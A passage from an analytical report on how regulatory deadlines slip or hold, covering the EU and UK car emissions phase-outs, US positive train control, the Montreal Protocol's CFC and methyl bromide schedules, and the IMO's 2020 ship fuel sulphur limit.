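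A firm that used the extra time would have the steepest cut to make in the last year, and the most reason to ask for relief again. The requests continued, as Kleit's model would predict. Seven months after the vote, the Commission proposed to weaken the 2035 target. The Environment Committee now wants an average over 2025 to 2029 for vans, which would raise the delay ratio of their 2025 step to 1.6.

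### From 100% to 90% or less

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90% cut in exhaust emissions from new cars for 2035. Pacheco's *EU carmakers to comply with 90% emissions reduction by 2035* reports that firms would have to compensate for the remaining 10% by using low-carbon steel made in the EU or sustainable fuels. A 90% cut leaves an average of about 11 grams of CO2 per kilometre, enough for one petrol car emitting 120 grams for every ten battery-electric ones. The EU had promised that new cars would have no exhaust emissions, so the proposal weakens the target even if cleaner steel saves as much CO2 as the petrol car emits.

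France, Sweden, Spain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal opposed loosening the limits further than the Commission had proposed, according to *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (Amelang, 2026). Most EU laws need the support of countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. These seven have about 36%, just enough to block a decision, but only about 21% without France. Germany wanted looser limits, and France wanted strict rules favouring European products in public spending. Each opposed the other's demand until October 2026, when France accepted looser limits and Germany accepted the rules in return.

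Newspapers had reported that the two governments would ask for a cut of only 80%. The deal they reached on 15 October left the headline figure at the Commission's 90% but dropped the duty to compensate for the remaining 10%.

The Environment Committee went further on 4 November, voting 48 to 30, with 2 abstentions, for a cut of 87.5%. It had backed the strict rule in 2022 by almost the same tally. Under the committee's version, described by Leroy (2026) in *Industrie automobile*, credits mainly for low-carbon European steel could cover up to 7.5 of the remaining 12.5 points, and firms would not have to compensate for the other 5. Vans would have to cut emissions by 35% in 2030, compared with 50% under current law and 40% in the Commission's proposal, and by 80% in 2035 instead of 100%. Cars built to run only on approved renewable or low-carbon fuels would count as zero-emission.

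The committee was stricter than France and Germany about plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine and a battery that drivers can charge. Their official emissions depend on an assumption about how often drivers plug them in. Both texts would freeze that assumption until the end of 2029, but the committee would allow this only for European-made cars with an electric range of 120 kilometres, compared with 80 in the Franco-German deal. The car would also have to reduce its power if its owner had not charged it in the last 750 kilometres.

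Ireland, which chairs the governments' negotiations in the second half of 2026, proposed a compromise on 5 December. Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice*, citing Bloomberg, describes a 90% cut, extra credit for electric cars made in Europe and permission for 4% of vehicles to run only on sustainable fuels. Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) adds that the new plans would drop the requirement to offset the remaining 10%.

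| Version | Cut for cars in 2035 | Treatment of the rest | Period for meeting the 2030 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | 100% | None left | Each year from 2030 |
| Commission, December 2025 | 90% | Firms compensate for all of it | Average of 2030 to 2032 |
| France and Germany, October 2026 | 90% | No compensation | Average of 2030 and 2031, plus credits saved in 2029 |
| Environment Committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | Credits for up to 7.5 points, nothing for 5 | Average of 2029 to 2031 |
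| Irish compromise, December 2026 | 90% | No compensation | Longer than in current law |

Only the first row is law. As of 7 December 2026, the governments had no common position, and their ambassadors were due to seek one on 9 December. The full Parliament had not voted. In April, Table.Media's *Automotive package* (2026) put that vote in late November, but by November Durán (2026), in *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*, expected it in December. The Parliament and the governments then have to agree on one text. Until they do, a carmaker planning for 2035 is legally bound to reach zero emissions, though every proposal under discussion would let it sell some cars with combustion engines.

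### The reasons given, and the sales figures

Germany, Italy and most carmakers cite weak demand for electric cars, high energy prices, a shortage of parts, and competition from China and the United States as obstacles to the phase-out. Sales figures show mixed demand.

| Year | Battery-electric share of new cars, EU | Same, UK | UK quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14.6% | 16.5% | None |
| 2024 | 13.6% | 19.6% | 22% |
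| 2025 | 17.4% | 23.4% | 28% |

The battery-electric share of new car sales in the EU fell in 2024, as carmakers were warning about fines. The main cause was probably Germany's abrupt decision to end its purchase subsidy in December 2023. German sales of battery-electric cars fell by 27% the following year, while sales in the rest of the EU rose by about 5%. Carmakers also had some reason to hold back cheap electric models until the tighter emissions limit took effect in 2025, when those sales would count for more, and the figures cannot rule out that they did so.

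Growth resumed in 2025, but too slowly to meet the current law. If all other new cars emitted 120 grams, the 2030 limit would require about 59% of sales to be battery-electric, a gain of more than 8 percentage points a year from 2025, compared with 3.8 points in 2025 itself. Plug-in hybrids would lower the required share somewhat. Leroy's account of the committee's vote cites a simulation by a French research institute that puts the share at 36% in 2030 and 68% in 2035 once all the flexibilities are counted. Reaching 36% would take 3.7 points a year, about the same as the 2025 gain. The campaign group Transport & Environment had estimated that the Commission's milder proposal would still bring the share to about 85% in 2035.

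Demand also depends on policy. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily and long exempted electric ones, battery-electric cars took about 96% of sales in 2025. The claim that buyers do not want electric cars therefore applies only at a given price and under a given tax system. Italy and Poland still might not have matched Norway, which is rich and had started decades earlier.

The argument about Chinese competition is harder to settle because both sides use it. Carmakers say they need time and profits from petrol cars to catch up. Katharina Dröge, who co-leads the Greens in the German parliament, says in Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026) that the Franco-German deal creates uncertainty while China races ahead. Chinese brands roughly doubled their share of European sales in 2025, to about 6%. Much of that growth came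 from hybrids and petrol cars, which escape the extra tariffs the EU put on Chinese-made electric cars in 2024, so a slower phase-out would not have kept those cars out.

Jobs are being lost, but the best-known examples are not clear evidence that the 2035 target is to blame. Volkswagen decided to stop making cars in Dresden, and Ford has announced that it will stop making cars in Germany in mid-2028, blaming energy and labour costs as well as regulation. Both the Dresden plant and Ford's Cologne plant had switched to electric models. Their troubles are good evidence of weak demand for those models, but a looser CO2 limit gives rival carmakers less reason to sell electric cars and doesn't bring more orders to the factories that make them.

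The 2024 European election explains the timing better than the sales figures do. Battery-electric cars had a higher share of sales when the Commission proposed weakening the target than when the EU adopted it. By then the election had changed the Parliament, with heavy losses for the Greens and gains for parties further to the right. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, had opposed the ban and presented the committee's vote in November 2026 as a pledge kept.

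### Chargers as an outside dependency

Carmakers depend on cities to permit public charging points and on grid companies to connect them. Some carmakers have helped to pay for motorway charging networks, notably Ionity, a joint venture founded in 2017, but most public chargers depend on others. The EU has also set deadlines for public charging, as the EPA did for unleaded petrol. It has required member states to provide 1.3 kilowatts of public charging power for each registered battery-electric car since 2024, and to have fast-charging sites every 60 kilometres along the main trunk roads by the end of 2025.

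The number of public charging points in the EU rose by 40% during 2024, from about 630,000 to about 880,000, so a lack of new chargers did not cause that year's fall in electric car sales. The chargers were unevenly distributed, however. About three in five were in the Netherlands, France and Germany, which did not help drivers in countries such as Romania.

The Commission has estimated that the network will need 3.5 million charging points by 2030, while the carmakers' association has put the need at 8.8 million. Reaching these totals from the end of 2024 would require about 440,000 or 1.3 million new points a year, respectively, compared with the 250,000 added in 2024. Even the lower estimate would require much faster building, so the carmakers have a fair point about the 2030 step. Their argument is weaker for 2035, because builders will have had five more years.

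Investment in chargers also depends on the target, because charging companies invest according to how many electric cars they expect, and the CO2 limits are their best guide to that number. Chris Heron of E-mobility Europe, an association that lobbies for electric transport, told Pacheco that mixed signals could undermine the investment that battery makers, carmakers and electricity grids need. Transport & Environment's *Joint Letter on the Revision of the CO₂ Emission Standards* (2026) similarly objects that counting combustion cars as clean would make the signal to the market less clear. If they are right, weakening the target because chargers are scarce will mean that fewer are built.

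### The carmakers that wanted to keep the date

Some carmakers asked the EU to keep its 2035 target. In September 2025 Volvo Cars and Polestar were among more than 150 companies from the electric-car industry that signed a letter defending it. When the Commission proposed lowering it to 90% three months later, Polestar's chief executive, Michael Lohscheller, argued that backtracking would damage Europe's ability to compete.

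Volvo and Polestar stood to gain financially from a strict rule, like the leading firm in Puller's model. Polestar sells only electric cars, and in 2025 both companies joined a pool with Mercedes-Benz, which needed their low average emissions to meet its limit. A weaker limit makes such help less valuable. Their support for a strict rule is therefore evidence that some firms could comply, but poor evidence about whether Volkswagen or Renault could.

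Volvo's record complicates its case. In 2021 it promised to sell only fully electric cars by 2030. In September 2024 it dropped that promise and aimed instead for 90% to 100% of its sales to be electric or plug-in hybrid. The reasons it gave included slow charger construction and the withdrawal of subsidies. It still thought 2035 was feasible.

In December 2025, the carmakers' association welcomed more flexibility but said its members had shown their commitment by investing hundreds of billions of euros and launching more than 300 electrified models. Most large firms had spent money on both electric cars and combustion engines, and a later or looser target protects what they spent on engines. The industry's split over the target follows how firms divided that spending more closely than it follows their opinions about batteries.

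### The UK's movable date and its fixed quotas

In November 2020 the British government announced that sales of new petrol and diesel cars and vans would end in 2030, with some hybrids allowed until 2035. On 20 September 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed the 2030 deadline to 2035, citing the cost to families. If the new deadline had stood, the delay ratio would have been about 1.5.

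Eight days later, however, his government confirmed yearly quotas, which took effect in January 2024. Zero-emission cars had to make up 22% of each carmaker's sales in 2024, 28% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, rising to 80% in 2030 and 100% in 2035, with a fine of £15,000 for each car short of the quota. The quotas were law, whereas the 2030 ban had been a statement of policy. Since carmakers had to reach 80% in 2030 with or without a ban, Sunak's announcement affected at most a fifth of that year's sales. Some firms that had planned around 2030 still objected, including Ford's British arm, which complained that relaxing the date would undermine the consistency it needed from the government.

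The Labour government elected in 2024 restored the 2030 deadline, and in April 2025 it decided what the deadline would cover. Sales of new cars with only a petrol or diesel engine must end by 2030, but all full and plug-in hybrids can be sold until 2035, and small makers of sports cars are exempt. New petrol and diesel vans can also be sold until 2035, so the government did not restore the original date for vans. It kept the quota percentages for electric cars but cut the fine to £12,000 and extended the alternative ways to comply. Until 2029, a firm can borrow from its own future quotas or earn credit by cutting the CO2 from its other cars, mostly by selling more hybrids. A firm can therefore comply with fewer electric cars than the percentages seem to require.

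British sales fell short of the headline quota in both 2024 and 2025, and firms could cover the gap with these flexibilities. Even so, the battery-electric share rose by nearly 7 percentage points in two years, against fewer than 3 in the EU. Both the quotas and British company-car tax, which strongly favours electric cars, contributed to the rise. The quotas led firms to discount electric cars, by £4.5 billion in 2024 according to the industry's trade body, or nearly £12,000 a car. Although this is the industry's own figure, it is plausible because a firm should be willing to discount a car by any amount below the £15,000 it would otherwise pay.

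### What the interim steps did

The EU's 2025 emissions limit let people test carmakers' promise of zero emissions in 2035 years before the deadline. In 2024, with a decade left, the average new car was 13 grams of CO2 per kilometre over the limit. The limit probably also pushed carmakers to act, since the electric share of new car sales rose by almost 4 percentage points in the year it took effect.

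But the same step also attached a near-term cost to a distant goal, and the industry could use de Meo's figure of €15 billion in its campaign. The UK's quotas had a similar effect. In November 2024 Stellantis announced that it would close its van factory in Luton, partly blaming the quotas, and a month later the government opened the consultation that led to the easier terms of April 2025.

The 2025 step is a good explanation for the three-year average, but its role in weakening the 2035 target is less certain and at most partial. Germany had tried to loosen the target in March 2023, long before any carmaker faced a fine under the 2025 limit, and the European People's Party had also backed loosening it before the 2024 election.

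The size of the steps may matter as much as their number. The EU's limit stays flat for five years and then falls by almost half, from 93.6 grams in 2029 to 49.5 in 2030. Every proposal now under discussion would soften that drop by spreading compliance over several years. The UK's quota rises every year, by between 5 and 14 percentage points until 2030, so a firm that falls behind has a smaller gap to close and can make it up with the next year's sales. Both the EU and the UK made concessions under pressure, but the UK has so far adjusted how firms comply without changing the percentages.

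## Automatic train braking in the United States

US law gave railways until 31 December 2015 to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver fails to. When the railways asked for more time that year, Congress made part of the extension depend on how much equipment each one had installed. They finished in December 2020, five years late but just before the extension's final deadline. The EU and the UK, by contrast, eased their car targets by letting firms spread compliance over several years.

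### How it works

Positive train control links equipment on the train, beside the track and in a control centre. In the version that the largest freight railways chose, the control centre sends the train's computer a map of the line, the speed limits and how far the train may travel. The computer finds the train's position by satellite, and radio units beside the track report the state of the signals and switches ahead. The computer continually recalculates the train's stopping distance. If the train is running out of room to stop, the computer warns the driver, and if the driver does not react in time, it applies the brakes. The system can prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and accidents at work zones and wrongly set switches. It cannot prevent most accidents at level crossings or the deaths of people who walk on the tracks.

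The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, first recommended an automatic braking system in 1969. A predecessor of the freight railway BNSF ran one on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1993, then gave up because it was expensive and immature. By 2008 Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was using another on parts of its line between Washington and Boston. But nobody had made one work across the national freight network, where trains often run on another company's track. *Positive Train Control* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts more than 20 major components in the system, many of them first-generation technology. The mandate therefore required the industry to develop some of the technology as well as install it.

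The railways also had little commercial reason to hurry. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), the rail regulator found that the costs outweighed the safety benefits.

### The first deadline

In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a deadline at the end of 2014 and a power to extend it by two years. In August 2008 the Senate passed a narrower bill with a deadline at the end of 2018. On 12 September, while the two chambers were negotiating, a commuter train in Los Angeles whose driver had been texting ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The president signed the final law on 16 October, with a deadline of 31 December 2015. *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015), by the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail safety regulator, notes that Congress had removed any power to extend the deadline.

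The 2008 law included some supervision. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2008) required each railway to submit a plan within 18 months. The regulator had to approve or reject the plan and check every year that the railway was following it, and could fine a railway that was not. But the law did not specify how much work a railway had to complete each year.

In practice the yearly checks were weak, and officials admitted to GAO that the railways' annual reports were too thin to track progress. The railways' plans also went out of date, partly because the regulator could not fully approve a plan with a completion date after 2015. One commuter railway said this had left the status of its plan unresolved. The deadline thus discouraged railways from filing the realistic schedules that the regulator needed to judge how late they would be.

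The requirement was weakened as well as delayed. After the freight railways' association sued, the regulator made it easier to leave out lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most toxic chemicals by the end of 2015. That and other changes cut the network covered by the requirement from about 70,000 miles to about 60,000, though the lines removed were among the less dangerous.

### Spectrum, permits and suppliers

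The system needs radio spectrum, which the railways had to obtain from existing licence holders. The seven largest freight railways formed a company to buy licences together. Commuter railways had a harder time, because some holders refused to sell, some asked for terms the railways considered unreasonable, and others were in court over who owned the licence. The commuter railways' trade association reported in April 2015 that more than half of these railways still lacked the spectrum they needed.

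The freight railways lost at least a year over permits for antennas. The Federal Communications Commission must review how new antennas affect the environment and historic sites, including places sacred to Native American tribes. In 2013, after a tribe complained about one tower, the commission learned that the railways had put up about 10,000 radio poles without this review. It asked them to stop building while it designed a faster process, which both sides agreed to in 2014. The commission had no procedure suited to so many poles, but the railways had also built them without permission, and the rail regulator had not foreseen the problem.

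Only two companies made the central servers, two made the onboard computers and three made the trackside units. One small railway could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large freight railway intervened. Each railway's system also had to work with the trains of other companies that used its track, and one large freight railway had 260 such tenants to assess. The regulator was another possible bottleneck because it had to approve safety plans that could exceed 5,000 pages. It spent about seven months on the first plan.

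In 2015 GAO asked 29 railways which problems were affecting their progress or might do so.

| Problem | Railways that named it |
|---|---|
| Integrating and testing the components | 22 |
| Developing the components | 21 |
| The regulator's testing and approvals | 21 |
| Installing the components | 19 |
| Making systems work across companies | 19 |
| Waiting for a large freight railway or Amtrak | 16 |
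| Funding | 11 |
| Antenna permits | 8 |
| Radio spectrum | 7 |

The railways wanted an extension when they were surveyed, so they had a reason to name many problems, but spectrum and permits still came last. The survey understates the effect of permits because the worst of that dispute was already over, but the year lost to it cannot explain a five-year delay. Engineering problems caused much of the rest. One small freight railway found thousands of defects when it tested its system. The central server for the main freight version, which the industry had expected in 2014, was still in final testing in 2015.

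### The threat to stop the trains

In 2013, GAO advised Congress to let the regulator extend the deadline case by case. Congress still had not done so in May 2015, when an Amtrak train derailed at high speed in Philadelphia and killed eight people. The system was not yet working on that stretch of track. By then, most railways were clearly going to miss the deadline.

The regulator said it would enforce the law from 1 January 2016. Its schedule of fines allowed it to charge a railway up to $25,000 a day for each section of track knowingly left unfinished. At the maximum rate, a railway with 100 unfinished sections would have owed about $900 million in a year, although the regulator could have charged much less.

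The railways answered that they might stop running trains. Union Pacific announced that without an extension it would refuse to carry the most toxic chemicals from 30 November 2015 and would suspend passenger trains by the end of December. These two kinds of traffic made the system compulsory. Agri-Pulse's *Implementation schedule for safety system could halt rail service* quotes a letter in which BNSF's chief executive questioned whether his company should run trains in knowing violation of federal law.

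The threat was self-interested, since 27 of the 29 railways in GAO's survey wanted an extension. It was also plausible, because a railway that had an accident on an unequipped line after the deadline could have faced larger claims for damages. No large freight railway had much to gain from strict enforcement. One of them and the industry's association told GAO that the first railway to finish could be at a disadvantage, because early faults in the system would slow its trains. In Puller's model, by contrast, a firm that is ahead of its rivals wants a tough rule.

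Both houses of Congress passed the extension by voice vote, and the president signed it on 29 October 2015, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on H.R. 3819* (2015). Union Pacific's ban on toxic chemicals was a month away. Congress extended the deadline when it had almost no other option left, as the time-inconsistency argument predicts.

### What the second deadline required

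The new law gave every railway until 31 December 2018 and let each one earn up to 24 months more. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018) sets out the conditions for the extra time. A railway had to:

- install all the equipment in its plan by the end of 2018
- acquire all the spectrum it needed by the same date
- finish training its employees
- certify in writing that it would comply fully by a stated date
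- have the system working, or on trial with ordinary trains, on most of its required network if it was Amtrak or one of the largest freight railways, or start such a trial on at least one part of the network if it was smaller

The government had to grant the extra time to any railway that met the conditions. Officials could check most of these conditions by counting, unlike the good-faith effort that carmakers had to show to get a one-year suspension under the 1970 Clean Air Act.

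Individual plans, yearly reviews and fines all dated from 2008. The 2015 law also required each railway to state how much equipment it would install and how many employees it would train by the end of each year, and let the regulator fine it for falling short. Such a fine was easier to use than one for missing the final deadline, because it would fall on one railway at a time and missing a yearly target did not make it illegal to run trains. The regulator also had to publish each railway's annual report within 60 days. Before the new law passed, it had told railways to report their progress by mid-September 2015 and update it every month. Its November 2015 oversight plan kept the monthly updates, as GAO later recorded.

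The new arrangement had two weak points. First, the railways chose their own yearly totals, and in December 2015 Congress barred the regulator from approving or rejecting the revised plans, though the regulator could still demand missing information. Second, the regulator could let smaller railways meet some other test instead of the trial on ordinary trains, so they could qualify for more time without having begun that trial.

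### Did the milestones cause the finish?

The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The railways were originally given 7.2 years and took 12.2, a delay ratio of 1.7. The ratio would have been 1.2 if the deadline had been 2018, the date the Senate preferred.

Measured from October 2015, the end-2018 deadline has a ratio of 1.6, almost as bad as the first one. In September 2018 only eight railways, all of them commuter lines, expected to meet the deadline without an extension, according to Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018). Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2020) reports that almost all the railways received the two extra years. The outer limit at the end of 2020 did not slip.

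| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| End of 2012 | About a third of trackside units installed; under 1% of locomotives fully equipped |
| End of 2015, as the freight industry projected that summer | 76% of trackside units installed; 39% of locomotives fully equipped |
| Early 2018 | In operation on 45% of freight-owned track and 24% of passenger-owned track |
| June 2018 | About half of 40 railways still installing equipment |
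| End of 2019 | More than three-quarters of railways in advanced testing or finished on their own track |
| December 2020 | In operation on all required route miles |

The early 2018 figures come from Lincoln Daily News' *Two-thirds of U.S. commuter railroads may not meet crash technology deadline*, which also mentions recent fatal crashes in South Carolina and Washington State that the system could have prevented. The June 2018 figures come from GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018). The table cannot show whether the overall work sped up after 2015 because the measures change from row to row.

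The simplest alternative explanation is that the work was nearing its end anyway. When GAO asked in 2015, before the new milestones existed, the latest completion date any railway gave was December 2020. CSX and Norfolk Southern, two of the four largest freight railways, both gave that date. Several railways said an extension would not change their plans. The share of fully equipped locomotives was also rising by about 13 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2015, and at that rate the railways would have equipped the last one in the autumn of 2020.

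But the railways probably installed the equipment faster than that. To qualify for more time, a railway needed all of it in place by the end of 2018, and almost all of them qualified. They therefore equipped the remaining 61% of locomotives in about three years, or about 20 percentage points a year. Some of this increase in pace would have happened without the milestones, because the railways had already partly equipped many of those locomotives by 2015. They didn't need to install the trackside units any faster, since at their earlier pace they would have finished them in 2017.

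The milestones also seem to have helped the slowest railways. In March 2018, GAO found that as many as two-thirds of 29 commuter railways might not have allowed enough time to meet the 2018 deadline or qualify for an extension. The Federal Railroad Administration named the twelve railways most at risk at the end of that month. About three months before the deadline, nine commuter railways were still at risk of not qualifying for an extension (U.S. Senate, 2018). Most of these must have caught up in time, since so few railways went without an extension, although some may have qualified under the easier tests open to smaller railways.

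The railways' individual forecasts are the best evidence that the work did not simply follow its own schedule. In 2015 BNSF expected to finish in December 2017 and Union Pacific in December 2018, but both needed an extension in 2018, perhaps partly because they were waiting for other companies' trains. New York's two large commuter railways also expected to finish in December 2018 but took until December 2020. Several of the earlier forecasts slipped, as the planning fallacy predicts, but none past the legal limit.

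On this evidence, the milestones probably kept the finish from slipping past 2020, the year the slowest railways had expected all along, rather than bringing it forward. They may have done this partly by making the final deadline easier to enforce. In 2015 almost every railway was going to break the law, so strict enforcement could have disrupted traffic across the country. By the end of 2019 most were in advanced testing or had finished on their own track, so a railway that missed the 2020 deadline would have been one of a few. The MTA's two commuter railways in New York could have cited late software and the COVID-19 pandemic to justify more time. According to the MTA, one of them was still activating software on part of its fleet on 3 December 2020, four weeks before the deadline.

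## Deadlines that held: ozone-depleting chemicals and sulphur in ship fuel

In October 2008, Congress gave American railways until 2015 to install automatic brakes, and governments agreed that ships would have to burn much cleaner fuel from January 2020. The railways finished five years late, but the fuel rule took effect on time. Under an older agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals, rich countries ended nearly all their consumption of the main chemicals at least four years before the first deadline set for doing so.

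### The Montreal Protocol's moving schedule

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, and halons put out fires. Both drift up to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and destroy ozone there. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. The original text, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set no end date for CFCs or halons. It froze each rich country's CFC consumption (production plus imports minus exports) at the 1986 level from July 1989 and then required two cuts.

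The members tightened the schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The later rows below come from two UN Environment Programme (UNEP) documents, *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992).

| Agreed in | CFC cuts from the 1986 level, rich countries | Halon cuts from the 1986 level, rich countries |
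|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | 50% from 1995, 100% from 2000 |
| 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | 100% from 1994 |

The London text set the first end date, 9.5 years ahead, but rich countries had to stop consuming halons after 3.5 years and CFCs after 5.5, which gives delay ratios of about 0.4 and 0.6. Not every step moved earlier, because the London text dropped the 20% cut due in 1993. For the next two years, the first compulsory CFC cut on the schedule was a larger one due in 1995.

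World consumption fell faster than the schedule required. Voronoi's *Emissions of Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer have Fallen Dramatically* (2024) reproduces the UNEP figures below, which are in thousands of tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys.

| Year | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1,085 | 218 |
| 1989 | 1,042 | 187 |
| 1993 | 489 | 86 |
| 1996 | 178 | 46 |
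| 2000 | 147 | 26 |
| 2005 | 44 | 4 |
| 2010 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

By 1993 the world had more than halved its CFC consumption, five years before the 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve theirs. After 1996, most of the remaining consumption was in poorer countries, which had until 2010 to phase out CFCs and met that deadline. Consumption totals can be negative when countries destroy or export more than they make.

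These are governments' own reports, so they leave out illegal production. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again.

Some countries missed the 1996 date. Russia told the other members in 1995 that it could not comply, and it closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000 with foreign money. Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan were still in breach in 2004, according to UNEP's *Information provided by the Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2005), but together they consumed less than 75 tonnes.

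### Why the ozone dates held

Few firms made the chemicals. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and even in 2004 only 20 countries reported producing any substance the treaty controlled. A government could end its country's supply by dealing with a few factories, without policing every refrigerator owner.

The large producers also expected to sell the replacements. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Customers had little reason to pay more for a substitute while they could still buy cheap CFCs. As in Puller's model, a firm with a lead in the new technology could gain from a strict rule. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* shows that by 1990 speakers were citing manufacturers' progress on substitutes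 and calling for shorter deadlines.

A country could not profit by staying outside the treaty. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they later had to ban imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when it calculated its consumption, so those exports counted against its allowance.

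Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could comply ten years later than rich ones. The original agreement included this later date, so it does not count as slippage. In London the members added a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' extra cost of switching. China and India, which had stayed out of the original agreement, joined in 1991 and 1992.

The voting rules favoured tightening the schedule. The treaty required expert panels to report on the science, technology and costs before each review, the first of which was due in 1990. Members could then change the schedule by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote of countries that together accounted for half of consumption. The 50% cut due in 1998, however, would go ahead unless members cancelled it by a two-thirds vote of countries with two-thirds of consumption. Changes to the schedule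 bound every member without new ratification, so they could not stall in national parliaments. Adding a new chemical did require ratification, and in October 2005 ten of the 189 members still had not ratified the London additions.

### Inhalers and strawberries

The Copenhagen deadline for CFCs, unlike the London one, let members keep making CFCs for uses they jointly agreed were essential. The main one was inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases, in which a CFC propelled the drug. Replacing the CFCs took years because manufacturers had to reformulate each medicine with a new propellant and then show regulators that it was still safe and effective.

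A very small part of the CFC phase-out did slip. The London agreement had required zero consumption from 2000, but in 2004 the European Community still consumed 196 tonnes (less than 0.1% of its baseline) and the United States 1,340 tonnes (about 0.4%), mostly under these exemptions. American patients could buy the last CFC inhalers until the end of 2013.

The deadline for methyl bromide slipped much further. Farmers inject this gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1995 the members agreed that rich countries would stop using it by 2010, and in 1997 they brought the date forward to 2005. They also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, where a farmer had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments applied for exemptions in advance, usually a year at a time, and an expert committee reviewed each request.

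The limit for rich countries was 30% of the baseline in 2004 and should have fallen to zero in 2005. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for about 37% of its baseline, to be met partly from existing stocks. It kept applying for smaller exemptions, the last of which was in 2016. Measured from 1995, that is a delay ratio of 1.5 against the original date of 2010. Against the 2005 date, the ratio is 2.6, the same as for California's electric-car quota.

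Even these figures make the result look better than it was, because the treaty does not count methyl bromide used to treat traded goods for pests. In the United States, this uncounted use averaged more than half the counted use between 2001 and 2006.

The exemptions did shrink, and world consumption of methyl bromide, as the treaty counts it, fell from 38,665 weighted tonnes in 1991 to 12,587 in 2005 and 323 in 2015. But farmers had been able to treat the 2005 deadline as the start of a negotiation over exemptions. Unlike CFC production, methyl bromide use was spread over thousands of farms, and whether an alternative worked depended on the crop, the soil and the pest.

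### Ship fuel: 2020 or 2025

Ships traditionally burned heavy fuel oil, a cheap residue of refining. Burning it produces sulphur oxides, which harm people's lungs and cause acid rain. In 2008 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, decided that the limit on sulphur in ship fuel would fall from 3.5% to 0.5% in 2020. Ships could also comply by using another fuel, such as liquefied natural gas, or by fitting a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust so that a ship can keep burning the old fuel.

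The 2008 decision called for a review by 2018 of whether refiners could supply enough low-sulphur fuel. If they could not, the IMO could postpone the limit to 2025, which would have meant a delay ratio of 1.4.

Two groups of consultants disagreed about whether refiners could make enough fuel. A consortium led by CE Delft, a Dutch research firm, did the official study and found that they could in all three of its demand scenarios. EnSys and Navigistics, in a rival study whose sponsors included an oil industry association and the shipowners' association BIMCO, warned of "extreme difficulty" and possible infeasibility. Bunker Index's *Presentation of 2020 fuel availability study at MEPC 70* (2016) shows that much of the dispute was about whether refineries would have enough equipment to process the sulphur they removed. CE Delft assumed that they would, while EnSys calculated that they would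 not. Neither position was absurd, and a committee that wanted a delay could have cited the EnSys study.

In October 2016 the IMO's environment committee chose 2020 as the deadline for the sulphur limit. *The likely implications of the new IMO standards on the shipping industry*, by Halff, Younes and Boersma, reports that many shipowners and analysts had expected a postponement because the committee had originally planned to decide by the end of 2018. A decision a year before the deadline would have left unprepared owners too little time to comply, and postponement might then have been the sensible choice, as the time-inconsistency argument predicts. The committee avoided that situation by deciding more than three years ahead.

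### Closing the remaining loopholes

The 2020 date still came under pressure. In 2018 several large shipping nations and industry groups proposed an "experience-building phase", in which the IMO would collect data on fuel quality and shortages and perhaps amend the rules. They said they supported the date, but an earlier IMO rule on ships' ballast water had gone through a phase with the same name and had been delayed. The committee rejected the proposal that October. *What next as MEPC 73 rejects proposal*, from the marine fuel industry association IBIA, reports that most countries feared the proposal would send the wrong signal.

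At the same meeting the committee banned ships without scrubbers from carrying high-sulphur fuel for their own use, starting in March 2020. It is very hard to catch a ship burning the wrong fuel in the middle of an ocean, where the IMO has no inspectors. The ban let officials check compliance when a ship reached port, by taking a sample from its tank.

By then it was also too late to move the date lawfully. An amendment to the treaty takes effect at least 22 months after it is first circulated, so any change to the January 2020 limit had to be circulated by early 2018.

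### What refiners and shipowners did

Shipowners had good reasons to wait even if they believed the deadline would hold. Halff and colleagues point out that cleaner fuel cost more, so an owner who switched early would lose money to competitors. A scrubber or a gas engine cost millions of dollars, and whether it paid off depended on future fuel prices. Less than two years before the deadline, fewer than 1% of ships had scrubbers, by one count. Most owners planned to buy different fuel when the time came, which left refiners with the harder job of supplying it.

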